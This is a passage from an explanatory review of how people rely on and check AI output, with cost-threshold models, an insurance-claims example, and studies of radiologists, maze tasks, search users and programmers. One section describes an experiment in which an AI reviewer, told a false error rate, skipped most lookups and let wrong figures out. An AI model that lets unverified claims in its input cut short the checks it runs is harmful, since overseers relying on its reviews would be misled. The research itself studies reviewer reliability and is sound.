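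How the AI compares with radiologists also depends on the standard used to judge accuracy. When Agarwal and colleagues use the average opinion of the other participants who saw the patient's history, the AI outperforms only 43% of radiologists instead of 78%. A hospital that trusted that standard more would presumably give the AI fewer cases.

The calculation considers one abnormality at a time. If the AI decides whether a patient has airspace opacity, someone may still have to check the same X-ray for a broken rib, in which case the hospital saves little of the \$10. Radiologists might also change how they work. Under this policy, a radiologist who receives a case without a prediction can infer that the AI was unsure, which is information about the patient. Agarwal and colleagues leave such responses to future work.

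The policy also treats all radiologists alike, although 48% were more accurate with the AI than without it. Experience and unaided accuracy don't reliably predict who benefits. Agarwal and colleagues report that Martin (2026) found, in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, that radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more. A hospital could try giving AI predictions only to those radiologists, or giving everyone feedback on how often they are right.

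### Would practice or a newer AI change this?

The radiologists in the experiment had no chance to learn from their mistakes with this AI, and Agarwal and colleagues say that studying the effects of training would require a different or longer experiment. They also leave open whether their conclusions apply to generative AI.

Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an approved AI tool for detecting blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the tool's flags at first, but only 12% by the second year. Patient mortality didn't change.

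Radiologists' reliance can therefore change considerably with use, but rejection rates alone don't show whether radiologists became better at combining the tool's findings with their own. Researchers would also need to know how often the rejected flags were correct each year.

Follow-up scans provide some evidence about cases in which radiologists diagnosed a clot that the tool hadn't found. In 54% of these scans, the radiologist and the tool agreed within 30 days that there was no clot. Some of the original diagnoses were probably wrong, but treatment may also have dissolved some clots, and doctors don't rescan every patient.

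Bennouna estimates the two errors for newer systems, using ChatBench, a dataset of people answering test questions with a chatbot's help. The chatbots were GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, both from 2024. Assistance raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, far more than it did for the radiologists. Yet the chatbot users gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight a rational agent would. With GPT-4o, the best policy was to let the AI answer alone. Correcting how much people trusted GPT-4o would have added about 2.6 points to their accuracy, but the same correction would have added almost nothing for Llama.

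## When is checking an AI output worth the cost?

Participants in the experiments so far mostly had to judge an AI's advice from the information already in front of them. In many jobs, people can also check the advice by opening the source documents, redoing a calculation or ordering another test. Checking takes time, so it is worth doing only if the expected benefit is greater than the value of that time.

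Let $p$ be the probability that the output is wrong, given everything the person knows before checking. Let $L$ be the loss from an error that nobody catches, $d$ the detection rate (the share of errors that a check catches) and $c$ the cost of the check. For now, assume that fixing a caught error costs nothing. Using the output unchecked has an expected cost of $pL$. Checking it first costs $c$ and still leaves the errors that the check misses, for a total of $c + p(1-d)L$. Checking is better when

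$$c + p(1-d)L < pL, \quad \text{that is, when } pdL > c.$$

The checking threshold is therefore

$$p^* = \frac{c}{dL}.$$

The umbrella walker's radar followed the same rule, with a check that never missed.

### Which claims should the clerk check?

Suppose an AI decides insurance claims and a clerk can check its decisions. An uncaught error costs the insurer \$100 on average. A check takes \$4 of the clerk's time and catches 80% of errors. Checking a decision is then worth the cost if the probability that it is wrong exceeds 4/(0.8 × 100), or 5%.

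If the AI is wrong on 10% of claims and the clerk knows nothing else about them, the clerk should check every one. Checking none costs \$10 per claim. Checking all of them costs \$6 per claim, with \$4 for the checks and \$2 for the errors that get through.

Suppose the AI labels each decision as high or low confidence. The high-confidence group contains 75% of claims, of which 4% are wrong, and the low-confidence group contains the other 25%, of which 28% are wrong. Only the low-confidence group's error rate is above the threshold.

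| Plan | Claims that end wrong | Loss from errors | Cost of checking | Total per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check none | 10% | \$10.00 | \$0 | \$10.00 |
| Check all | 2% | \$2.00 | \$4.00 | \$6.00 |
| Check low-confidence claims | 4.4% | \$4.40 | \$1.00 | \$5.40 |

The cheapest plan lets through more than twice as many errors as checking everything. Of the 4.4 errors it lets through per 100 claims, 3 are in high-confidence claims that the clerk never checked. Under the outcome definition, all 3 are cases of over-reliance, but checking those claims would have cost more than catching 80% of the errors would have saved.

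The 5% threshold applies only to claims where an error costs about \$100. If an error on a large claim costs \$1,000, the threshold falls to 0.5%, and the clerk should check even large claims labeled high-confidence. The clerk therefore needs to consider the cost of an error as well as the confidence label, because a large claim with a 1% chance of error can be more worth checking than a small one with a 4% chance.

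Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, study how far a cheap signal like this label can replace an expensive check. They find that the signal has to be both calibrated, meaning its stated probabilities match the real error rates, and sharp, meaning it is often close to certain one way or the other. An AI that gave every claim a 10% chance of error would be perfectly calibrated, but the clerk would still have to check every claim at \$6 each. A sharper label that put 80% of claims in a group with 1% errors and the rest in a group with 46% would cut the average cost to \$3.44 per claim.

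Relying on an inaccurate confidence label can cost more than ignoring it. If the error rate were actually 10% in both groups and the clerk still checked only the low-confidence claims, the cost would be \$9, against \$6 for ignoring the label. *The Verification Tax* (2026) proves that an estimate of an AI's calibration made without comparing outputs with correct answers can be off by 50 percentage points or more in the worst case. This includes estimates based on a second model's judgment of the output or on whether the AI gives the same answer twice. Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm occasionally runs the expensive check on outputs it would otherwise have accepted, and uses the results to adjust its thresholds.

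### Repairs, false alarms and doing it by hand

Catching an error rarely saves the whole loss, because someone still has to correct it. Suppose that when the clerk rejects an AI decision, they process the claim again by hand, which costs \$20, including their time and occasional mistakes. Catching an error then saves \$80 instead of \$100. The clerk also wrongly rejects 5% of the AI's correct decisions and redoes those too.

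Write $R$ for the cost of a repair, $f$ for the share of correct outputs that the check wrongly rejects, and $F$ for the cost of each such false alarm. Checking is worthwhile when

$$pd(L-R) > c + (1-p)fF, \quad \text{that is, when } p > \frac{c + fF}{d(L-R) + fF}.$$

For the claims, this gives a threshold of 5/65, or 7.7%, so an AI that is wrong 6% of the time is no longer worth checking. The threshold would rise to 13% if the clerk responded to false alarms by replacing correct decisions with wrong ones, at \$100 each. Checking every decision of an AI that is wrong 10% of the time would then cost more than checking none.

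The clerk can also ignore the AI and process the claim by hand from the start. With the \$20 false alarms, the three options cost:

| Chance that the AI is wrong | Accept unchecked | Check | Do it by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | \$4.00 | \$6.40 | \$20.00 |
| 28% | \$28.00 | \$14.80 | \$20.00 |
| 50% | \$50.00 | \$22.50 | \$20.00 |

The clerk should accept the AI's decision if the chance of error is below 7.7%, check it between 7.7% and 43%, and do the claim by hand above that. Kiyani and colleagues prove that the best policy has this form whenever the signal is calibrated, where the third option is to reject the output outright. The middle range would disappear if a check cost more than \$12. The clerk would then do best to accept the AI's decision when the chance of error was below 20% and do the claim by hand otherwise.

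*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) allows the same calculation for real work, using figures from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks. Experts took 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review an AI's version, which GPT-5, a 2025 model, took about 4.5 minutes to draft. If experts have to redo unacceptable drafts from scratch, using the AI saves time only when at least 28% of drafts are acceptable. Graders preferred GPT-5's work to the expert's 39% of the time. If only those drafts were acceptable, experts would work 1.12 times as fast as without the AI. If every draft could be used or fixed instantly, they would still be only about 3.6 times as fast, because they would have to review each one.

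Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who chooses whether to use an AI and how carefully to check it, and who redoes the task after catching an error. They define the verification surplus as the expected gain from catching and redoing the AI's errors, minus the cost of checking. A caught error becomes a success only if the worker then gets the task right, which they assume happens as often as in the worker's unaided work. That may be optimistic, since someone who has just read a wrong answer can be drawn towards it.

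The model also predicts abrupt differences between similar workers. Suppose the AI is wrong on 40% of claims. Checking costs \$19 per claim for the clerk who catches 80% of errors, who should therefore check every AI decision. It costs \$20.60 for a colleague who catches 75%, who should therefore never open the AI's decisions. Neither has a reason to mix the two methods, because whichever is cheaper for one claim is cheaper for all claims with the same chance of error.

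### How long should a check take?

A check can usually be more or less thorough. The clerk could glance at a claim, spend ten minutes on it or phone the claimant. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026), which models chains of AI agents that pass work to one another, gives the rule that moving up a level of checking is worthwhile if the extra cost is no more than the extra loss it avoids.

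Suppose phoning the claimant adds \$6 to the cost of a check and raises the detection rate from 80% to 95%. On a low-confidence claim, the total expected cost, including the errors that still get through, is \$11.40 with the call and \$9.60 without it. Both are well below the \$28 expected loss from not checking, but the ordinary check is cheaper. The call catches another 15% of errors, so it is worth the extra \$6 only if the chance of error is above 40%.

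The same reasoning applies to minutes. Go back to free repairs and no false alarms, and suppose that a minute of the clerk's time costs \$1 and each minute of checking finds about a third of the errors still there. Four minutes then find 80% of errors, as before. The expected saving from each minute is:

| Minute | 4% chance of error | 28% chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| First | \$1.32 | \$9.23 |
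| Second | \$0.88 | \$6.19 |
| Third | \$0.59 | \$4.15 |
| Fourth | \$0.40 | \$2.78 |
| Fifth | \$0.27 | \$1.86 |
| Sixth | \$0.18 | \$1.25 |
| Seventh | \$0.12 | \$0.84 |

The clerk should stop checking when another minute would save less than \$1, which is after one minute on a high-confidence claim and six minutes on a low-confidence one. So although a four-minute check wasn't worthwhile for high-confidence claims, a one-minute check is.

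Lijo's model makes this precise. If an error is present, the time needed to find it is random with an average of $\kappa$ minutes, and the chance of finding it within $V$ minutes is $1 - e^{-V/\kappa}$. With $L$ and $R$ now also in minutes, the threshold and the best checking time are

$$p^* = \frac{\kappa}{L-R}, \qquad V^* = \kappa \ln\frac{p}{p^*} \quad \text{for } p > p^*.$$

In the claims example, $\kappa$ is about 2.5, so the threshold for checking at all is 2.5%, and the best checking times are about 1.2 and 6 minutes. The total cost falls from \$5.40 to about \$4.90 per claim.

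As a result, 2.5% of claims end wrong in both groups, although one started with seven times as many errors as the other. The clerk stops when the remaining chance of an error is too small to justify another minute of checking, whatever the chance was at the start. Lijo concludes that for someone who checks optimally, a better AI makes work faster without reducing the errors that get through, until the AI is good enough not to need checking. Faster checking does reduce those errors, because it lowers the chance of error at which the clerk should stop. If the clerk could find errors twice as fast, only about 1.25% of claims would end wrong in each group, and the best time to spend on a low-confidence claim would fall from 6 minutes to about 4.

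### Saving time by not checking

Lijo, an independent researcher, uses the model to criticise studies that measure the time AI saves without counting the errors left in the finished work. In his main example, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 minutes to repair if caught, and 10 hours to deal with if missed, so the checking threshold is 5/590, or 0.85%.

Now take a worker who believes the AI is ten times more reliable than it is. If the AI is actually wrong in 20% of drafts, the expected minutes per draft are:

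| | Knows the error rate is 20% | Believes it is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | 15.8 | 4.3 |
| Repairs | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Errors that get through | 5.1 | 50.8 |
| Total | 22.8 | 56.3 |

The over-trusting worker finishes about 12 minutes sooner, which a study that timed only the task would record as a benefit. But when the time spent dealing with the extra errors is included, the worker loses 33.5 minutes per task. Over-trusting leads to a net loss of time for any true error rate above 8.5%. Believing that the AI is ten times less reliable than it is loses only about 7 minutes.

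The exact figures depend on the assumptions that a draft contains at most one error that matters, the worker never raises a false alarm, and a repaired draft is always right. They also assume that the worker decides in advance how long to check and weighs the later harm from errors as if it were their own, which many employees have little reason to do. Finally, they assume that the worker is equally likely to find a remaining error in each further minute of checking.

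Lijo relaxes some of these assumptions. If the worker stops at the first error found, the rate of errors that get through is no longer constant, but it falls only from 0.84% to 0.60% as the AI's error rate rises from 2% to 30%. If the chance of finding an error rises or falls over time, the formula for the best checking time no longer holds. But over-trust never leads to more checking or fewer errors, whatever the relation between time and detection.

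The rule also requires a figure for the loss from an error, which many organisations don't have. They can instead calculate how large that loss must be for checking to be worth the cost. If the AI is wrong on 10% of claims and a \$4 check catches 80% of errors, checking is worth the cost whenever an error costs more than 4/(0.8 × 0.1), or \$50. A manager may find it easier to say whether errors cost more than \$50 than to name a figure.

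Lijo calculates a similar break-even point for an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% answered correctly. Those with GPT-4 and some training in using it took 26.2 minutes, but only 60% answered correctly. The AI saved consultants an average of 11.5 minutes each but led to 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred, so it was worth using only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to correct.

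He also tested the model on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short financial briefs that another Claude model had drafted. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered everything. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes lost and a missed error as 10 hours lost. A full check therefore took 27 minutes and would catch every error, so it was worth doing if the chance of error was above 27/600, or 4.5%.

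The reviewer largely followed this rule when Lijo told it the true error rate. It made no lookups in three quarters of the briefs when the rate was 2%, and checked every line when the rate was 10% or more. At 5%, where checking everything and checking nothing were almost equally good, it checked everything about half the time. It almost never made a partial check, although a single lookup caught about a third of the errors and would have been slightly better than either extreme at 2% and 5%.

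Lijo then told the reviewer that the error rate was 3% instead of the true 30%. The reviewer made no lookups in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when it was given the true rate. Using the time values in its instructions, it saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to errors. Warning it to treat the claimed rate as unverified barely helped. Lijo tested only one model, and the instructions spelled out the time values, so the experiment is better evidence that a false error rate can stop a reviewer from checking sensibly than that reviewers would check sensibly without such instructions.

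### Earlier work on supervising machines

The mathematics of optimal checking comes from work on searching for hidden targets. Lijo traces his detection formula to Koopman's 1946 report for the United States Navy. He traces his constant error rate to Koopman's later result that an optimal search leaves the same chance of a miss in every place worth searching.

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, propose using expected value to decide whether a person or a machine should watch for failures in an automated control system. Their method needs the miss and false-alarm rates of both the person and the machine, the costs and benefits of right and wrong decisions, and the prior probability of a failure.

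Whether a human or an automatic detector is the better choice depends partly on the prior probability of failure. Suppose a human operator misses 20% of failures and raises a false alarm on 1% of normal occasions, while a detector misses 5% and raises a false alarm on 5%. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the detector is better when failures occur on more than about one occasion in 375. Below that rate, the human is better because the detector's extra false alarms do more harm than the extra failures it catches would have done.

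Researchers on automation also call operators complacent when they monitor a reliable machine too little. Moray and Inagaki, in a passage from 2000 quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, objected that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". An operator with several instruments to watch can't look at all of them constantly, so even the best possible schedule of checks will sometimes miss a brief fault. A missed fault alone therefore doesn't show that the operator looked too rarely. To show that, one first has to work out how often the operator should have looked.

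*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns a cost to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation where one of several tasks was automated, then finds the division with the lowest cost. When applied to earlier data, the model showed that participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than the others did. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, which doesn't fit the explanation that they had grown complacent.

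The model also implies that the best monitoring strategy does not depend on how reliable the automation is. That seems to conflict with the checking threshold, since a more reliable system should need less checking. The two would be consistent if operators had to catch every failure within a fixed time, because the time limit would determine how often they had to check, even if failures were rare.

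### Checks that miss the same errors

The rule treats the detection rate as a known property of the check, but the rate can also depend on which errors the AI makes. If the AI misreads a smudged figure on a scanned form, a clerk who checks its decision against the same scan may misread the figure too. Suppose the clerk catches 80% of errors in a training exercise but only 30% of the AI's real ones. The basic threshold then rises from 5% to 13%, so checking an AI that is wrong on 10% of claims costs more than it saves.

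Detection rates from tests with planted errors need careful interpretation because they can depend on the kind of error planted. Averaged over different numbers of lookups, the detection rate for Lijo's AI reviewer was 89% for wrong figures taken from another company's accounts, which left a duplicate in the brief, but only 44% to 67% for other kinds of wrong figures. He had planned to repeat the test on the drafting model's own errors, but the model made none in 140 briefs.

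Overlap matters even more for a second check. After the clerk has passed a low-confidence claim, the chance that it is wrong falls from 28% to 7.2%, which is still above the 5% threshold, so a second check is worth another \$4 if it catches 80% of the remaining errors. The second check is worth nothing if the second clerk uses the same scan and misses exactly what the first one missed. A different kind of check, such as phoning the claimant, could be worth more than a second reading even if it caught fewer errors by itself.

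The $p$ in the rule also has to be the chance of an error that the check could reveal, and a check can come too early to reveal some errors. In the model of agent pipelines, checking an agent's input does nothing about the mistakes the agent then makes. Suppose an AI extracts the wrong data from 2% of claims and then miscalculates the payment on 10% of the claims where the data were right. Nearly 12% of payments are wrong, well above the threshold, but even a perfect check of the extracted data would save only \$1.80 per claim, less than the \$4 it costs.

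### Rare and very costly errors

Suppose that one kind of mistake costs the insurer \$1 million, while the check still costs \$4 and catches 80% of errors. Checking a claim is then worth the cost only if the chance of the mistake is above one in 200,000. The insurer should therefore check every claim if the chance is one in 100,000, but none if it is one in 300,000. An ordinary sample of claims would be too small to distinguish either chance from zero.

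Lijo gives a rule of thumb for how much evidence justifies not checking. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below the threshold $p^*$, a user needs about $3/p^*$ checked outputs with no errors. That is 352 drafts for his threshold of 0.85% and about 600,000 claims for the million-dollar mistake.

*The Verification Tax* reaches a related result about calibration. If an AI makes one-tenth as many errors, an auditor needs about a hundred times as many outputs with known answers to keep the uncertainty about its calibration smaller than its error rate, or about ten times as many if the auditor can choose which cases to test.

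The detection rate may also change. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people often miss rare targets in visual searches, so a clerk who has looked through thousands of correct claims may catch far fewer than 80% of the errors that remain. Using the normal detection rate would then overstate the value of checking.

Expected cost can also be the wrong thing to minimise. The rule treats a one-in-200,000 chance of losing \$1 million as equivalent to losing \$5 for certain. A large insurer might accept that, but one that would be bankrupted by the loss could reasonably pay much more than \$5 to avoid the risk. It could set $L$ higher than \$1 million to reflect the damage of going out of business.

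Alternatively, it could set a limit on the share of wrong outputs it lets through and look for the cheapest checks that stay within that limit. Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm does this, so its users don't have to assign a cost to an error. But the algorithm adjusts its threshold for accepting outputs only when an expensive check reveals a wrong one, so it would have almost no data to learn from if the error occurred once in 200,000 claims.

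## Do people check when checking pays?

A rational agent checks an AI's output when the chance of error is above the checking threshold. People may roughly follow that rule, or they may accept the output out of habit. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports the most direct test, five studies in which 731 people looked for the way out of a maze with an AI's help.

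### Five studies in a maze

Each maze had four possible exits, only one of them open. Easy mazes were 10 squares by 10, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. The researchers simulated the AI and usually set it to be right on 80% of mazes, close to the 83.5% that people solved alone in pilot tests. They didn't tell participants how accurate the AI was, but participants first practised with it on mazes where one suggestion in five was wrong, and learned after each one whether their answer was right.

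Some participants saw only the exit the AI suggested. Others also saw an explanation, usually a highlighted path to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could catch the mistake. Participants earned \$4 for about 20 minutes, with no bonus for correct answers in the first three studies.

The main measure was outcome-based over-reliance, or how often people accepted a wrong suggestion, which is fair here because they could catch every error. Vasconcelos and colleagues plot the rates in charts and report the differences as estimates from a statistical model, apparently in log-odds:

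| Change | Fall in log-odds of accepting a wrong suggestion (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Easy mazes instead of medium, suggestion only | 3.97 (2.53 to 5.48) |
| Adding a highlighted path, easy mazes | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| Adding a highlighted path, medium mazes | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| Adding a highlighted path, hard mazes | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| Highlighted path instead of written directions, medium mazes | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
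| Highlighted path instead of written directions, hard mazes | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
| Bonus of 50 cents instead of 1 cent per correct answer, hard mazes | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |

If people accepted half of all wrong suggestions, a fall of 0.93 in log-odds would lower that share to 28%, and a fall of 1.74 would lower it to 15%.

The first study, with 340 people, varied the size of the maze and whether people saw the highlighted path. The second added 170 people who read the path as a list of steps ("left, up, right") and compared them with the 170 from the first study who saw the highlighted path. The written directions worked no better than the suggestion alone, presumably because following them through a large maze is almost as much work as solving it.

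The third study reused 255 of these people and added 31 who saw more obvious displays. For 15 of the 31, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and they accepted none of the wrong suggestions. This shows that people don't follow an AI when they can see that it is wrong. It is weaker evidence of their willingness to check, because the blue line left them little to check.

The fourth study tested the bonuses on 114 new people. Each person did half of the mazes for 1 cent per correct answer and half for 50 cents. The highlighted path again reduced over-reliance, by 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36).

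In the fifth study, 76 people chose between working with the suggestion alone for 100 credits and working with an explanation for fewer credits. The smaller offer changed after each choice to find how much pay they would give up for the explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for highlights in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for highlights than for written directions. In a medium maze, 19 credits were worth just under 2 cents. The figures are rough because the published rule for changing the offer doesn't always move it in the right direction. Someone who accepted 50 credits and then 25 would next get an offer of 37.5 instead of one below 25.

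### A choice or a bias?

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that over-reliance is at least partly a strategic choice. In their account, people compare the effort of solving the task or checking the AI with the benefit of being right, and accept the AI's answer when the effort isn't worth it. An explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier. This could be why explanations did not reduce over-reliance in earlier experiments. Working through a written argument about a law-school admission question, for example, may take as much effort as answering the question.

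The rival view is that over-reliance is a cognitive bias. According to dual-process theory, people make many judgments quickly and intuitively, and deliberate only when something prompts them to. When they judge quickly, an AI's suggestion may anchor their judgment, and an explanation may make the suggestion more persuasive whether or not it is right. Supporters can point to a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which people accepted wrong advice less often when the interface forced them to think first, for instance by making them wait for the explanation, but also accepted correct advice less often.

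Vasconcelos and colleagues reconcile that result with their own account by suggesting that the forced thinking made it harder to simply rely on the AI. The maze results fit the bias view just as easily, since a large bonus or a glaring error might prompt people to think. The studies are evidence against the strong claim that people can't help over-relying. They also give no sign that the mere presence of an explanation persuades people, because those who saw the written directions accepted about as many wrong suggestions as those who saw no explanation.

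It is unclear how far the results extend beyond mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues had previously begun two similar studies with questions about Wikipedia passages, but stopped them early because there seemed to be no large effect. They suspect that even the longer passages were too easy to skim. Some participants also said they enjoyed the mazes, and people may be less willing to check when the task is less enjoyable, such as reviewing an insurance claim.

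### Moving in the right direction

People can respond to the effort and benefits of checking and still check far too much or too little. A rough calculation for the fourth study shows why. Suppose a participant expects the AI to be wrong one time in five, and a check always leads to the right exit. Checking then raises the expected bonus by 0.2 cents per maze when a correct answer earns 1 cent, and by 10 cents when it earns 50. At the study's base pay, a minute of the participant's time is worth 20 cents.

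| Time needed to check a maze | Cost of that time | Worth it for 1 cent? | Worth it for 50 cents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 5 cents | No | Yes |
| 60 seconds | 20 cents | No | No |

A participant might check 20% of mazes under the low bonus and 40% under the high one. If a check takes a minute, the higher bonus has moved them further from the best policy, which is never to check. If it takes 15 seconds, the higher bonus has moved them closer to the best policy, which is always to check, but they still skip 60% of the checks worth making. In both cases, the participant checks more when the bonus is higher, as the cost-benefit account predicts.

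In the first three studies, correct answers earned nothing extra, so an agent who cared only about money and time would have accepted every suggestion. Those who checked must have had other reasons, such as curiosity or a wish to do the job properly. They would appear to have checked too much if the benchmark left those reasons out.

Researchers can judge whether people checked when it was worthwhile only if they know the chance of an error and everything that determines the checking threshold. Vasconcelos and colleagues controlled the error rate and the bonus, and asked participants how accurate they thought the AI was, but they didn't combine these with the effort of checking to work out when people should have checked.

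Experiments on people that measured everything needed to answer this question are hard to find. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research on whether people notice AI errors while doing a task. All 18 studies in their summary table examined reliance, but only six examined checking. Blanchard et al. classify the maze studies as measuring reliance alone.

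Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky (2026) have registered a trial, *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, in which they vary the penalty for wrong answers, ask people how much they would pay for access to the AI, and measure how much people think it improves their chance of being right. The trial covers the loss from wrong answers and people's beliefs about the AI, but not the burden of checking.

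Researchers could set that cost by selling checks. Buchanan (2023), in *My new working paper with Will Hickman is up on SSRN*, describes an experiment in which readers could pay to have a paragraph fact-checked. Readers bought more checks when labels identified who or what had written the paragraph, apparently because the labels made them less sure of their own judgment. If researchers also fixed the reward for a correct answer and asked readers how likely an error was, they could work out which checks were worth the price.

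### Who clicks on the sources?

Outside such experiments, people rarely open the sources behind an AI's answer. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used browsing data from 2025 to study Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above some search results. People clicked a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

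The 1% figure alone doesn't show that people check too little. Suppose opening a source takes 30 seconds, which a user values at 10 cents, and the summary is wrong 10% of the time. If the source would reveal 80% of errors, opening it is worthwhile only when acting on an error would cost more than \$1.25. Skipping it is reasonable for a user settling an argument about a film, but not for one looking up the dose of a medicine. The 1% figure combines both kinds of search and doesn't count people who check the summary against what they already know.

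Chatbot users open sources more often, though still in a minority of cases. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), participants using ChatGPT hovered over references about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12% of the time, the highest rates of any system in the study. Participants using systems with less accurate references tended to accept answers without looking at the references. But they had no reason to check more on those systems unless they could tell which systems these were.

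Readers who open a source may still miss a problem. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) found that people spent more time on their first answer, and clicked more, when it came with references, but they trusted answers with invalid references about as much as the others. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), where some answers had randomly chosen citations, 83 of 197 participants checked at least one. Those who checked random citations trusted the answer no more than answers without citations, which suggests that some noticed the mismatch. If a reader would miss most errors even after opening the source, the checking threshold rises and skipping the source becomes more reasonable.

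A better test is whether people check more when an error is more likely or more serious. The users interviewed for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) often said they did. One user reported being more likely to check when a wrong answer would matter more, when the answer seemed illogical, and when they couldn't judge it from their own knowledge. These are sensible reasons under the threshold rule. But 11% of participants said they never checked, and people's accounts of their habits may not match what they do.

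*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) observed checking directly. Participants answered questions with a language model's help and could follow links or search the web. In the condition where the interface showed the model's uncertainty about its answer as a whole, they checked more when the model was wrong than when it was right. Useful checking would follow this pattern, but the result doesn't show whether they checked often enough.

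In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), checking varied mostly from person to person. Over six questions, 82 participants consulted sources outside the AI every time and 63 never did. The researchers conclude that checking is a personal choice. This pattern could reflect fixed habits, but it could also be rational. If all six questions seem equally risky, someone who finds searching easy should check every answer and someone who finds it tedious should check none. An experiment would need to mix safe and risky questions to distinguish habit from rational choice.

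### Programmers and their reviews

Programmers are a useful group to study because reviewing code was part of their job before AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports on screen recordings of 44 tasks on which developers could use AI. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Three quarters of the developers said they read every line the AI wrote.

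Reviewing code line by line may no longer be practical now that AI agents can change many files at once. In a survey for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% of 202 developers agreed that it couldn't keep up with the code that agents produce. About half found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. The developers said they reviewed agents' code by comparing the result with the requirements (63%), inspecting the changes (56%) and relying on automated tests (38%).

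Developers can rationally stop reading every line if they concentrate on the changes where a mistake is likely or would be serious. The survey offers some evidence that they do this, since only 7% said they reviewed changes with a lot of AI-written code in roughly the same way as other changes. But it doesn't show how many faults each method missed or how serious those faults were, so it can't show whether the developers chose well.

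Scientists who write code seem to favour the cheapest checks. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) classified about 500 descriptions of how researchers had checked AI-written code:

| Check | Share mentioning it |
|---|---|
| Ran the code to see whether it worked | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Compared results with a known benchmark | 7.5% |
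| Used a test suite | 2.8% |

Running the code is worth doing first because it takes seconds and catches anything that crashes. But it won't catch a program that runs and calculates the wrong average. That kind of error is probably more harmful in a published result, so a scientist who only runs the code may well be checking too little. The true shares could be higher, since people may not have mentioned everything they did.

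People can also check too much. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes an experiment at Meta in which an AI turned programmers' comments on colleagues' code into suggested fixes. Reviewers who saw the fixes spent 5.5% longer looking at the code, because they felt responsible for checking them. The code's author could also see each fix, so the reviewer may often have duplicated the author's check. When Meta collapsed the fixes so that reviewers saw them only if they chose to, the extra time disappeared.

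A check can also be worthwhile for an employer but not for the person who has to do it. Huang and colleagues allow for this by giving the worker and the institution separate payoffs. In the insurance example, the insurer's checking threshold was 5%. If the clerk bears all the effort of checking but loses only \$10 for each \$100 error, say through a lower bonus, the clerk's own threshold is 50%. A clerk who checks nothing may therefore be acting rationally while costing the insurer money.

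### Higher stakes, less time

Higher stakes don't always have the effect they had in the mazes. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) tested 876 people with and without AI advice, and with and without something at stake. The advice lowered accuracy by 19.9 percentage points without stakes and by 12.7 points with them, so stakes recovered only about a third of the loss. In *Raising the Stakes*, people who faced higher stakes took longer to decide but gave in to wrong advice more often, although that difference was only a trend.

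One possible explanation is that more effort always helps in a maze, because anyone can trace the path. When people can't settle the answer by thinking harder, higher stakes give them little extra reason to check. They may spend the time convincing themselves that the AI is right, or rely on its answer to avoid being responsible for an error.

Under time pressure, each check uses a larger share of the available time, so even a rational agent would check less. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, 28 participants gave AI advice an average weight of 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). The researchers treat this increase as a sign of growing dependence on the AI. It may be, but a pathologist with less time to examine a slide also has good reason to give the AI's estimate more weight. To show that participants relied on the AI too much, researchers would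 have to compare the increase with that of a rational agent under the same deadline.

Telling people that an AI makes mistakes doesn't reliably make them check. Blanchard and colleagues report that the standard warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" had no clear effect on how medical students used its advice. Most users probably know this already, and the warning doesn't help them decide which answers to check. Descriptions of where a particular AI tends to fail worked better, helping people catch errors in three tasks. This fits the threshold rule, because such a description raises the estimated chance of error for some answers and lowers it for others.

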